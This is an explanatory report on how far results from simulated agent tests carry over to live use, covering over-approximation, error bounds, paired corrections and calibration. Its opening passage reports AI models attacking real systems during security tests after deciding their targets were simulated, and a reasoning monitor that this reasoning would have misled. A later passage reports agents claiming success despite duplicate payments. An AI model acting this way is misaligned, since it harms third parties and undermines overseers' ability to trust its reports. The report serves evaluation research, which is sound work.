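Harmful behaviour in a simulated test may reveal little about live use, since an agent that correctly sees that its targets don't exist harms nobody by attacking them. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. When Anthropic re-created the most serious incident in a simulation, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right about that, they might have done no harm on systems that they believed were real.

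Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because agents also mistake live systems for simulated ones. Suppose that an agent makes this mistake in a share v of live runs and then behaves as it does in a recognised simulation. The fidelity gap becomes

G = (w − v)(r_a − r_0)

If v equals w, there is no gap and the simulated result applies in full. The value of v depends on the kind of work. OpenAI has reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, so v is probably small in everyday use and most of the gap remains. But v may be much larger when a live system resembles a security exercise.

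There is also reason to doubt the formula's assumption that the belief influences the behaviour. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run and restarted the model from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When AISI re-ran its own incident, models that continued the attack mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of runs.

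If an agent justifies an attack by calling its targets simulated, a tester who discards every run with such a statement will discard the behaviour the test was meant to find. These statements can also mislead an automated evaluator. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved.

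Some agents' behaviour does seem to depend on what they believe about their target. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, although it mostly carried on when researchers restarted it from earlier points. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often after researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

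Bad behaviour in a simulation the agent has recognised should count as evidence of what it might do in live use, but is a poor estimate of how often it would do it. An agent's own judgement of what is real is not a reliable safeguard. However, the AISI and Anthropic incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests without the developers' usual filters, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The evidence is most relevant to agents that do security work on networks that mix real and simulated systems, and much less relevant to an agent that handles refunds for a shop.

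## What a pass in a stand-in implies about the live environment

Bad behaviour in a stand-in at least shows what an agent might do, but a pass is harder to interpret because the live environment may return a response that the agent never received during the test. Researchers who check programs against scripted environments have long had this problem, and they know a condition under which a pass also holds in the live environment.

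### When a proof carries over

A run is a sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Let L be the set of runs that could happen in the live environment and M the set that could happen in the model. Suppose that

L ⊆ M

and that no run in M contains a forbidden action X. Then no live run contains X either, because any live run is also in M. A model that contains every live run, and perhaps some impossible ones, is called an over-approximation. A method is sound if it never passes a program that breaks the rule.

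The argument works only if the checker examines every run in M, because a sample of a thousand runs proves nothing about the others, however complete the model is. X must also be visible in the run. "The agent never sends a second payment request" is visible, but "the supplier never receives the money twice" depends on the bank's records, so the model would have to include those too. Dennis and colleagues avoid this problem because, as described earlier, their proofs concern the agent's own records. A rule against choosing anything the agent believes to be unsafe would still allow it to pay twice if it believed the first payment had failed.

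Modellers prefer too many responses to too few because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed fault. An impossible response adds runs to M, and if the agent does X in one of them, the checker raises a false alarm that somebody has to investigate. A missing response removes runs from M, and if the agent would have done X in one of those, the checker passes a faulty program. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which an over-approximation exposes every possible violation but may mix true and false alarms. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) defines such a false alarm, or spurious counterexample, as a violation that exists in the simplified model but not in the original one.

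Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier shows what this takes in practice. It checks device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes the tool's model of Windows as deliberately hostile. When a driver asks for a resource, for example, the model allows the request either to succeed or to fail because of a shortage, and the tool follows both outcomes at every such call. This exposed a fault in a Windows driver that code reviews and extensive testing had missed. If a user pulled a laptop out of its docking station just as Windows was closing the parallel port, the driver completed the same request twice, which could destabilise the whole system.

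The tool reported 206 defects in 126 drivers that had been in use for years. Ball and colleagues investigated 65 of these and found that 12 were false alarms. The tool can remove some false alarms automatically by checking whether the driver's own code rules out the reported sequence of steps. It can't check the environment this way because it doesn't have the Windows source code. All the false alarms came from mistakes in the rules or the environment model, which people had to correct.

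*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports that a later version of the checker reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of drivers, counting inconclusive checks as false alarms. Microsoft then required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass the check. While building the new version, the team found that the old one had sometimes restricted its simplified model of a driver too much. The model was meant to include every possible run but left some out, which led to what the team calls "false verification".

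### Why emulated tools and replicas lack this guarantee

An emulator writes one plausible response to each call. In principle, a language model gives almost any text some small probability, so the emulator may well be able to write the live tool's response. But a response with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in a thousand runs, and nothing requires the tester to try it. Emulators also write responses that the live tool never would, such as the made-up refusals described earlier.

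A replica usually gives one response to a given action in a given state. If it runs the site's own code with realistic settings and data, that response is one the live site could give, but the replica may never produce the live site's time-outs and conflicts. An imitation can also contain rules that its builder guessed.

| Responses in the stand-in | What the absence of a failure shows, if the tester has tried every run | What a failure shows |
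|---|---|---|
| Every live response, plus some impossible ones | The failure can't happen live | Little, until someone confirms that the responses could occur live |
| Only real responses, but not all of them | The failure can't happen with the responses included | The failure can happen live |
| Some real responses missing, some impossible ones added | The failure can't happen with the responses included | Little, until someone confirms that the responses could occur live |

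Most emulated tools and imitation websites belong in the last row, and their testers never try every run.

A model built from recordings can still be an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every sequence the system can produce, along with some it can't. *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) describes a method that builds such a model by checking it against the original system and keeping any behaviour it can't rule out. But this method needs a form of the system that a checker can analyse. The builder of a website replica usually has only recordings of a few visits, and fills each gap with one guess instead of keeping all the possibilities.

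A tester could systematically test a few important calls, for example by trying four outcomes for every payment: success, refusal, a time-out before the charge and a time-out after it. But the number of combinations grows as quickly as in a scripted environment, and the agent may act differently each time it meets the same combination.

### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers through an online service that sometimes processes a payment but times out without confirming it. The agent resends any request that times out, but the stand-in always confirms payments.

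In a stand-in where no request ever times out, an agent pays a $200 invoice, the evaluator finds one payment of $200, and the run passes. Another thousand runs pass for the same reason. The first time a confirmation is lost in live use, the agent sends a second request and the supplier receives $400. The evaluator judged every test run correctly, but the double payment could not occur in the stand-in.

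Adding time-outs to the stand-in may not be enough, because the same time-out message can have several causes. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three: the service never carried out the request, is still working on it, or has carried it out but doesn't yet show the result. The right response also depends on whether the service accepts idempotency keys, which are labels that the agent attaches to requests. The service carries out requests with the same key only once. The table applies the paper's scoring to the $200 invoice and shows how many payments the supplier eventually receives.

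| Agent's response to the time-out | Service never paid | Payment still in progress | Paid, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without a valid key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a time-out in the stand-in always means that the payment never went through, retrying without an idempotency key is always harmless there, and the test rewards a habit that causes double payments in live use.

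Liu, Liu and Lu therefore judge the decision separately from its result. They count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the original request has ended without effect in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. This applies over-approximation to a single decision. In one experiment on software tasks, they showed GPT-5.6 Luna an extra, invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". Luna made an unjustified retry in 11 of 40 decisions. Each of these retries would have succeeded if the original request had failed, but would have created a duplicate in the other two situations.

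*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much the rate of duplicated actions depends on the cause of a fault. Nine models worked with six coded services, including billing and email, while the simulator introduced faults. When the service had carried out a request and only the confirmation was lost, frontier models instructed to do everything exactly once checked the records before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in progress, they found no record of it, retried, and duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. A tester who simulated only lost confirmations would have concluded that these agents rarely duplicate actions.

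In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. An evaluator that relied on these reports would have missed most of the duplicates, even in a stand-in that included the right fault.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking before retrying significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested. But Li proves that checking alone can't always prevent them. Suppose the service doesn't accept keys and the agent always completes a failed payment within ten minutes, which means sending a second request in that time. Now suppose the first request hasn't failed and will go through after twenty minutes. For the first ten minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would see after a failure, so it sends the second request and the supplier is paid twice. Waiting longer solves this only if the agent knows the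 longest time a request can take.

When Li let every tool that changes something accept an optional key, the duplicate rate across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%. A stand-in whose payment tool accepts keys can therefore make an agent look much safer than it will be with a live service that doesn't.

### How much a small difference can matter

A stand-in might differ from the live environment only rarely. Suppose that, after any history of actions and responses, the probability of any set of next responses differs by at most ε between the two. If ψ_s and ψ_r are the failure rates in the stand-in and in the live environment over runs of T steps, then

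|ψ_r − ψ_s| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

To see why, suppose the same agent works in both environments at once and makes the same random choices. As long as the two histories are identical, it takes the same actions in both, and we can pair the environments' random draws so that the next responses match with probability at least 1 − ε. All T responses therefore match with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, and when they do, the agent gets the same result in both environments.

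*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for Markov chains, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. An agent's test is a Markov chain if we treat the whole history as the state.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent runs in the stand-in without a failure. If its true failure rate there were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. This gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in the stand-in. With ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the bound on the live rate is higher by

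1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points, for a total of about 26.3%. A million clean runs would reduce the 0.3% to almost nothing but leave the 26 points unchanged. The table shows how many points the difference between the environments can add for other values of ε and T.

| ε | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 26.0 | 63.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

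The payment agent reaches this worst case. If the live service loses 1% of confirmations and the agent makes 30 payments, it has a 26% chance of paying someone twice, compared with zero in the stand-in. Bian and Abate use an example with the same structure to prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

The bound covers the worst case, in which every mismatch ends in failure, and most differences do less damage than that. If only one mismatch in twenty ended in failure, the 26 points would shrink to 1.3. The bound was also loose in an example from Bian and Abate, who used a simplified weather model with an ε of 0.001 to calculate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. The bound allowed an error of about 0.003, but the actual error was 0.0004.

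The bound also depends on the worst possible history, so one badly emulated tool can push ε to 1 even if the agent never calls it. For a particular agent, we can instead average the difference at each step over the histories it reaches, then add up the averages. The total is usually smaller but doesn't apply to other agents.

Testers rarely know ε, because they would have to know how often the live environment gives each response after each history. If a service times out in 1% of calls, testers need about 300 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one time-out, but a long history may occur only once.

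The measured error rates of emulators are averages over a chosen set of calls, not values of ε, but they suggest that ε is often too large for the bound to be useful. The best simulated office tools described earlier agreed with the real ones on success or failure in 94% of test calls. If ε were 0.06, the bound would add 84 points over 30 steps.

Grouping similar responses makes ε look smaller. If every differently worded message counts as a different response, an emulator that never reproduces the live wording has an ε near 1. A tester might treat all messages that mean "payment approved" as one response, but the bound then holds only if the agent reacts to them all the same way. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was called a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the invalid key was called an "Alternative key string". Two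 larger models used the valid key every time, so a grouping that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for another.

Comparing only the next response can also miss a difference in stored state. Bian and Abate show that under a weaker definition of closeness, two systems can differ by at most ε at each step and still have opposite outcomes after two steps. For example, a live shop and its stand-in might both reply "order received" while only the live shop stores the order as refundable. Every later refund request would then succeed in the live shop and fail in the stand-in.

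Transcripts can at least show that a stand-in is far from the live environment. Suppose a judge reads one transcript, chosen by a coin toss from live use or the stand-in. Let d be the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of any event over the whole run. Bian and Abate show that the best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. A judge who is right 80% of the time therefore shows that d is at least 60 percentage points. Failure rates may differ by less, since the judge may have noticed something harmless. A judge who does no better than chance doesn't show that d is small, because a better judge might notice more.

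### "This failure can happen"

A single failed run in a stand-in can support the claim that the same failure is possible live, if the tool responses that led to it could also occur live. The tester can look for those responses in the live tool's code, documentation or logs. For the double payment, one logged time-out after a charge would be enough.

The strongest objection is that the failure is a false alarm. An emulator might invent a rule that refunds over $100 need a manager's password, and the agent might then search for one. If the live shop has no such rule, the agent's search in the emulator does not show that it would search for passwords in the shop.

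An agent's next action depends on its input, its settings and chance. If the same input could occur in live use, the agent would be just as likely to misbehave there, even if it misbehaved in the test because it recognised the simulation. That recognition undermines the test result only when the input contained signs of the simulation that could not appear in live use. The tester can remove those signs and run the agent again from the same point.

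### "Agent A is better than agent B"

To compare two agents, a tester needs to run both on the same tasks from the same starting states, often enough to rule out chance. If G(A) and G(B) are their fidelity gaps, and ψ is now the success rate, then

ψ_r(A) − ψ_r(B) = [ψ_s(A) − ψ_s(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)]

If the gaps are equal, they cancel, which is why a ranking can be right even when both scores are far too high.

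The main objection, as with the bot checks described earlier, is that something missing from the stand-in may affect one agent more than the other. Suppose agent A completes 95% of payment tasks in the stand-in and agent B completes 92%. A repeats any request that times out, while B uses idempotency keys. If 10% of live tasks involve a lost confirmation and A fails all of them, A's live success rate falls to 85.5% while B's stays at 92%, which reverses the ranking from the stand-in.

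Zhu and colleagues call a comparison robust if it holds under a range of conditions chosen in advance, such as several kinds of time-out. If agent A leads under all of them, it is more plausible that A also leads in the live environment, though a condition nobody thought of could still reverse the result.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish between comparing models and comparing complete agents. If A comes with software that attaches a key to every payment, a better score doesn't show that its language model is better. In Li's results, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate check could reveal the fault. When it couldn't, differences in the tools' rules, such as whether they accept keys, accounted for 81%.

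### "The failure rate is below a limit"

This claim needs the most evidence. The test tasks have to reflect the mix in live use, the evaluator has to catch nearly all failures, and the tester needs an upper bound on how much the stand-in understates the failure rate. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1% and the agent has completed 1,000 runs of 30 steps without a failure. The sampling upper bound on the failure rate in the stand-in is then 0.3%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points for the difference between the environments. Without further information about the agent, ε would have to be below about 0.00023, or roughly one response in 4,300.

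The strongest objection is that a response missing from the stand-in may cause nearly all the live failures. More runs can't rule this out, because they only repeat the responses that the stand-in includes. Adding the missing fault shows how often the agent fails when the fault occurs, but estimating the live failure rate also requires data from live use on how common the fault is. Li's 56% failure rate, for example, applies to episodes in which the simulator had introduced a delayed request. At the same rate in live use, agents would duplicate about one payment in 18,000 if the fault affected one in 10,000, and about one in 180 if it affected one in 100.

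A tester who can't bound how much the live service differs from the stand-in can still make a conditional claim, such as that the failure rate is below 0.3% as long as the live service always answers and otherwise behaves like the stand-in. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs, even if they are stronger than the guarantee requires. Assuming that no time-out ever follows a charge would be enough to rule out double payments, but the agent can't detect when that assumption is false. It can detect a time-out, so the company could instead assume that no request times out, and have the agent pass the case to a person whenever one does.

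This precaution doesn't catch every duplicate. In another fault Li describes, the network delivers one request twice and the agent receives an ordinary confirmation. Frontier models produced a duplicate in 74% of these episodes, and a monitor that watches only for time-outs would not have flagged them.

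## Using live evidence to correct stand-in results

A tester can also measure the difference between stand-in and live results on a few tasks and use it to correct the results of many stand-in runs. Survey statisticians have made similar corrections for decades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general version in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many easily obtained predictions from a machine-learning model and a few real measurements. In agent testing, the stand-in results serve as the predictions and the live results as the measurements.

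### The paired correction

The tester draws tasks at random from the kind the agent will meet in live use and runs N of them only in the stand-in. A further n tasks become paired tests, which the same agent attempts in both the stand-in and the live environment. Let F be 1 if the agent succeeds in the stand-in and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for the live environment. The corrected estimate of the live success rate is

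ψ̂_r = (1/N) Σ F_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − F_i)

The first sum covers the tasks run only in the stand-in, and the second covers the pairs. The second term is an estimate of the fidelity gap G with its sign reversed, so it lowers the result if the stand-in is too easy. The estimate is right on average however poor the stand-in is, because any error that the stand-in adds in the first term is subtracted in the second. But a poor stand-in makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

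Var(ψ̂_r) = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

With a thousand stand-in runs the first part is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the pairs. If a share b of the pairs pass only in the stand-in and a share c pass only live, then

Var(Y − F) = b + c − (b − c)²

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 1,000 stand-in runs, and the tester also runs 50 separate tasks in pairs, once in the stand-in and once live. If 8 of these tasks pass only in the stand-in and 2 pass only live, the average live-minus-stand-in difference is (2 − 8)/50, or −12 points, and the corrected estimate is 68%. The variance is 0.16/1,000 + 0.1856/50, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 6.2 points. The table compares this with two other results. In all three, the agent passes 40 of the 50 paired tasks in the stand-in, so the live runs alone would give the same estimate as the correction.

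| Pass only in the stand-in | Pass only live | Corrected estimate | Standard error with the correction | Standard error from the 50 live runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 76% | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 8 | 2 | 68% | 6.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 4 | 68% | 7.4 points | 6.6 points |

With two disagreements, the tester would need about 197 live runs to match the corrected estimate's precision without the stand-in, so using it saves almost 150 live runs. With ten, 56 live runs would be enough, so the thousand stand-in runs save only six. With fourteen, the tester would get a better estimate from the live runs alone.

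The stand-in therefore reduces the live testing needed only when it rarely disagrees with the live site. A large overall gap doesn't by itself prevent that saving, since the last two rows have the same 12-point gap, and a small one doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5's results on ShopArena's twins differed from those on the live shops by 0.3 points overall but disagreed in 26.8% of matched runs. With 50 such pairs, the standard error would be 7.3 points with the correction and 6.3 without it.

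Some disagreements come from the agent's own randomness. The tester can reduce these with little extra work by running each paired task several times in the stand-in and using the average as F.

The tester can also give the stand-in less weight. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) multiply the stand-in results by a number λ, where 1 gives the estimate above and 0 ignores the stand-in. In the case with ten disagreements, the best λ is about 0.57 and reduces the standard error from 6.2 to 5.7 points. They choose λ from the data and claim that the resulting intervals always improve on those from live data alone.

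*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this claim holds only for large samples, because the tester has to estimate λ from the same few pairs. With n pairs of normally distributed results, the method helps only if the correlation between stand-in and live results is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 10. The formula for pass-or-fail results is more complicated, but the general pattern is the same. The paper also finds that using the same pairs to choose λ and calculate the estimate tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the pairs into halves avoids this, but raises the required correlation for 50 pairs to about 0.21.

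### What the correction saved in robot tests

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They tested the objects in sets of 60, both on the real arm and in simulation, and added hundreds of simulated runs with other objects.

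The first controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and using the simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over a quarter. For a more general controller tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. When the researchers left out one of the four positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

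The omitted position was harder than the others, both in reality and in simulation. The simulator's results evidently separated hard positions from easy ones but couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop. A website replica may have the same limitation. It could reduce the number of live tests needed for a mixture of easy lookups and long purchases, but not the number needed for long purchases alone.

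Adding simulated runs soon stopped helping. In the four-position test, the main method gained little beyond 500 extra runs, because the 60 pairs limited its precision. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for this limit when the weight is ideal:

Var(ψ̂_r) = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Even with unlimited stand-in runs, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between stand-in and live results can reduce the number of live runs needed by at most 25%, and one of 0.9 by at most 81%. At 0.72 the limit is 52%, about twice the reduction Badithela and colleagues achieved with a method that always gives the simulation full weight.

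In their work on driving and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues also trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the situation. These predictions can correlate considerably better with real results than the simulated results do, but the pairs used for training can't also be used for the correction. For a web agent, such a model might learn that success in the copy poorly predicts success on the live site when the task involves a search filter.

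These savings come from tests of robots and vehicles, so they don't show how much a tester would save with emulated tools or copied websites. The guarantee also depends on drawing the pairs and the extra stand-in runs from the same mix of tasks. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this because they took the extra simulated objects from other collections and removed those that had no real counterpart.

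### Failures that the pairs don't reveal

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 0.5% of live tasks and never in the stand-in. The harm will be absent from a sample of fifty pairs about 78% of the time (0.995^50). The formula then gives a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Fifty clean live runs exclude only rates above about 5.8%, and the thousand clean stand-in runs can't improve on this, because the failure doesn't happen there. Excluding rates above 1% takes about 300 clean live runs. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat rare extremes and known failure modes as separate parts of validation.

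Testers also can't run the most dangerous tasks live. If these make up 10% of all tasks and the agent succeeds in 68% of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 61% to 71%, before accounting for sampling error. That range may be acceptable for a success rate, but a similar range is nearly useless for a harm rate, since most of the harm may come from the omitted tasks. Applying the correction from the safe tasks to the dangerous ones would be a guess, and probably a bad one for website copies, because payments and refunds are the parts of a site that builders can explore least.

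A correction estimated for one agent may not fit another. Seshadri and colleagues' study of emulated customers, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), sorted tasks into six levels by how often agents succeeded with simulated users. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the simulation understated success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Some of this pattern may be chance, because a task that looks hard through bad luck in one set of runs will tend to look easier in the next. But if the pattern is real, the average correction depends on the mix of tasks and can change sign. The correction could also differ between agents on the same tasks, because a better agent may find a hard task only moderately difficult.

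A stand-in can also favour a particular agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the simulated user gave one selected agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of quality checks detected the bias. Comparing paired live and stand-in results from a different agent wouldn't reveal it either.

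Each new agent therefore needs its own pairs. The tester can still use the old agent's live results, because Luo and colleagues' method accepts logs from an earlier version of a system in place of a simulator. If the old and new agents succeed on mostly the same tasks, the old results may predict the new agent's live results better than the stand-in does.

### Varying the stand-in on purpose

When live tests are too dangerous or too few, the tester can change the stand-in and check whether the agent still does well. Robotics engineers use a version of this called domain randomization. They vary friction, lighting and other properties of a simulation so that a controller has to cope with a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones.

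Liu and colleagues propose doing the same for language-model agents by varying how often tools time out, return incomplete data or charge a fee. For the agent that pays invoices, the tester could also change the invoice layout or give two suppliers similar names. The task and the correct answer should stay the same, so that any new failure is probably due to the change.

In D'Oro and colleagues' DigiWorld benchmark, each of the 15 phone apps has roughly ten versions of its data, visual theme and opening screen, so about 4,300 task instances yield more than 3.2 million checked configurations. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to build a website and another to add pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and network delays. A further agent then follows the intended solution in a browser to confirm that the task is still possible. Only 934 of 1,260 generated tasks passed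 this check, so without it a tester could easily have blamed agents for failing impossible tasks.

To turn the results into an estimate of the live failure rate, the tester needs the real frequency of each condition, which logs from live use can supply. If condition k affects a share w_k of live tasks and the agent fails at a rate r_k under that condition in the stand-in, then

failure rate ≈ Σ_k w_k r_k

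Suppose a payment service's logs show that it loses 1% of confirmations and delays 0.1% of payments long enough to cause a time-out. In Li's experiments, described earlier, frontier models duplicated 0.5% of actions after lost confirmations and 56% after delays of this kind. An agent that duplicated payments at these rates, and never under normal conditions, would pay twice in about 0.061% of cases, or one in 1,600. The delays would cause over 90% of the duplicates, even though they are rarer than lost confirmations.

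This estimate still omits any fault that the tester didn't include. If 10,000 logged payments contain no other kind of fault, such faults probably affect no more than 0.03% of payments, so they would add at most 0.03 percentage points to the estimate even if the agent failed every time one occurred. But this limit is justified only if the log records enough detail to reveal an unfamiliar fault.

### Replaying what the live system returned

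A log also contains the live service's real responses, which have none of an emulator's errors. A tester can show them to a new agent without touching the live system. If a payment timed out last month after the bank had taken the money, the tester can restore the conversation up to that point and ask the new agent for its next action. The tester can repeat this trial many times, even though such a decision might come up only once in a thousand live tasks.

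As with saved emulator responses, though, the recording is only valid until the agent does something different from what was recorded. Luo and colleagues describe two ways developers of automated cars handle this. In the simplest replays, the car's decisions have no effect on what happens next, so developers can judge each decision but not its consequences. In more complex replays, simulated traffic reacts to the car, which reintroduces the simulation's errors.

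A tester who only wants to know whether an agent would resend a payment doesn't need a response to that action, but one who wants to see how the agent recovers from a double payment needs an emulator or a replica. For human responses, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions and compares their replies with 569 real ones from 89 tasks. The model that judges success receives the goals, the changed code and the agent's actions but not the user's messages, so a simulated user who praises bad work can't directly influence the verdict.

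Logs are also a biased sample because they contain the situations that the previous agent or human worker encountered, and a new agent may encounter others.

### Checking assumptions after release

Ferrando and colleagues proposed a monitor for proofs about autonomous systems. It could also be used for agent tests, once the tester has written down the assumptions built into the stand-in. How quickly the monitor can respond depends on the assumption.

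Some assumptions concern a single event, such as "every payment response contains a confirmation number". The program can check this as soon as the response arrives and stop the agent before its next action. Others concern a rate, such as "at most 1% of calls time out", and can only be checked over many calls. If the rate were exactly 1%, a thousand calls would produce about ten time-outs, and the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%. An alarm set at 20 would therefore rarely go off by mistake, but if calls were timing out more often than assumed, the agent might make hundreds of payments before the alarm went off.

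The responses that the agent receives don't reveal every broken assumption. For example, the network might deliver one payment request twice. To catch this, the company would have to compare its invoices with the bank's records each day. It would find the duplicate payment too late to prevent it, but perhaps early enough to recover the money and pause the agent.

Live use can also supply new pairs of live and stand-in results. The company picks some completed tasks at random, including failures, and has the agent repeat them in the stand-in from a copy of the original starting data. Luo and colleagues also start with the live run, recording a drive and then simulating it. The sample can then include some high-stakes tasks that nobody would run live just to test the agent, once the agent does them in real use. The company has to save the starting data before each task because it may be impossible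 to reconstruct later.

### How a calibration ages

A correction describes the live site only as it was when the correction was measured. *WebCanvas* (2024), which built a benchmark of live web tasks, sampled 780 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 96 of them (12%) had expired. Yuan and colleagues say this took one year. At that rate, about 23% would expire in two years, but Yuan and colleagues also cite Xue and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that nearly half had become outdated in about that time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second also counts tasks whose reference solutions are out of date. Neither measures how much an agent's fidelity gap changed.

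If 12% of 50 paired tasks expire, the tester loses six. The other 44 are no longer a random sample, because tasks on stable sites are more likely to remain usable. Changes to a site can also invalidate the evaluator. The benchmark in *WebCanvas* checks whether an agent passes through certain key points on a site, and Xue and colleagues note that these checks can become invalid even when the task is still possible.

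*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measures how website redesigns affect agents when the tasks and data stay the same. It uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The table shows the success rates of a small model, Qwen-3 4B, before and after training on only the oldest version.

| Agent | Oldest version (v1) | v2 | v3 | v4 | Typical current design (v5) |
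|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Trained on v1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% |

A tester using a replica of the oldest version would find almost no difference between the two agents, but the trained one succeeds only about half as often on the v5 design. A correction measured on the untrained agent would miss most of this decline. An agent trained on the first five versions succeeded about 30 to 32% of the time on each of them and 29.7% of the time on a sixth it had never seen, so variety during training helped considerably.

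The versions imitate decades of change, so they exaggerate how much changes to a site are likely to affect an agent in one year. The tests also used small open models, and larger ones may adapt better. The experiment is still good evidence that a redesign can affect two agents very differently, and a correction calculated before the redesign can't account for that difference.

Testers can keep a correction current by running new pairs regularly, but small batches detect only large changes. At the best-case agreement rate above, ten pairs a month would give a standard error of about 6.3 points. A known site redesign or rule change is therefore a better reason to repeat the calibration than a small shift in the monthly estimate.

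### What NASA asks of a simulation

Aerospace engineers have long had to decide how far to trust simulations of flights they can't safely test. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA wrote a general standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, first issued in 2008. It requires analysts to tell decision-makers how credible a simulation's results are, along with the results themselves. The 2008 edition rates credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. The last column of the table compares these factors with the agent tests described so far.

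| Factor | What it asks | Agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the simulation do what its designers specified? | Partly met for replicas, which some teams check in a browser; emulators often lack a full specification |
| Validation | Do its results match the real system? | Rarely met; the closest paired test covers three shops |
| Input pedigree | Where do the data come from, and how good are they? | Partly met with recorded or imported data; not met when an emulator invents a balance |
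| Results uncertainty | How large is the possible error? | Some teams report chance error; few include the fidelity gap |
| Results robustness | How much do results change when conditions do? | Partly met by DigiWorld and TimeWarp |
| Use history | Has it worked for similar purposes before? | Long for comparing agents, short for predicting live results |
| Management | Do its makers control versions and changes? | Partly met, for example by WebArena-Verified's checksums |
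| People's qualifications | Do the builders and users have suitable training and experience? | No common requirement |

Agent testing comes closest to meeting the demands that don't require access to the live system, such as version control and tests under varied conditions. It is weakest on validation, which requires live results. The paired correction would help with both validation and results uncertainty, because a team can use the same 50 tasks to measure the gap between stand-in and live results and to estimate the uncertainty of that measurement.

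The standard also judges credibility for an intended use. If a company wanted to know how often an agent issues refunds it shouldn't, a shop replica with good paired results on product searches would earn little credit for validation.
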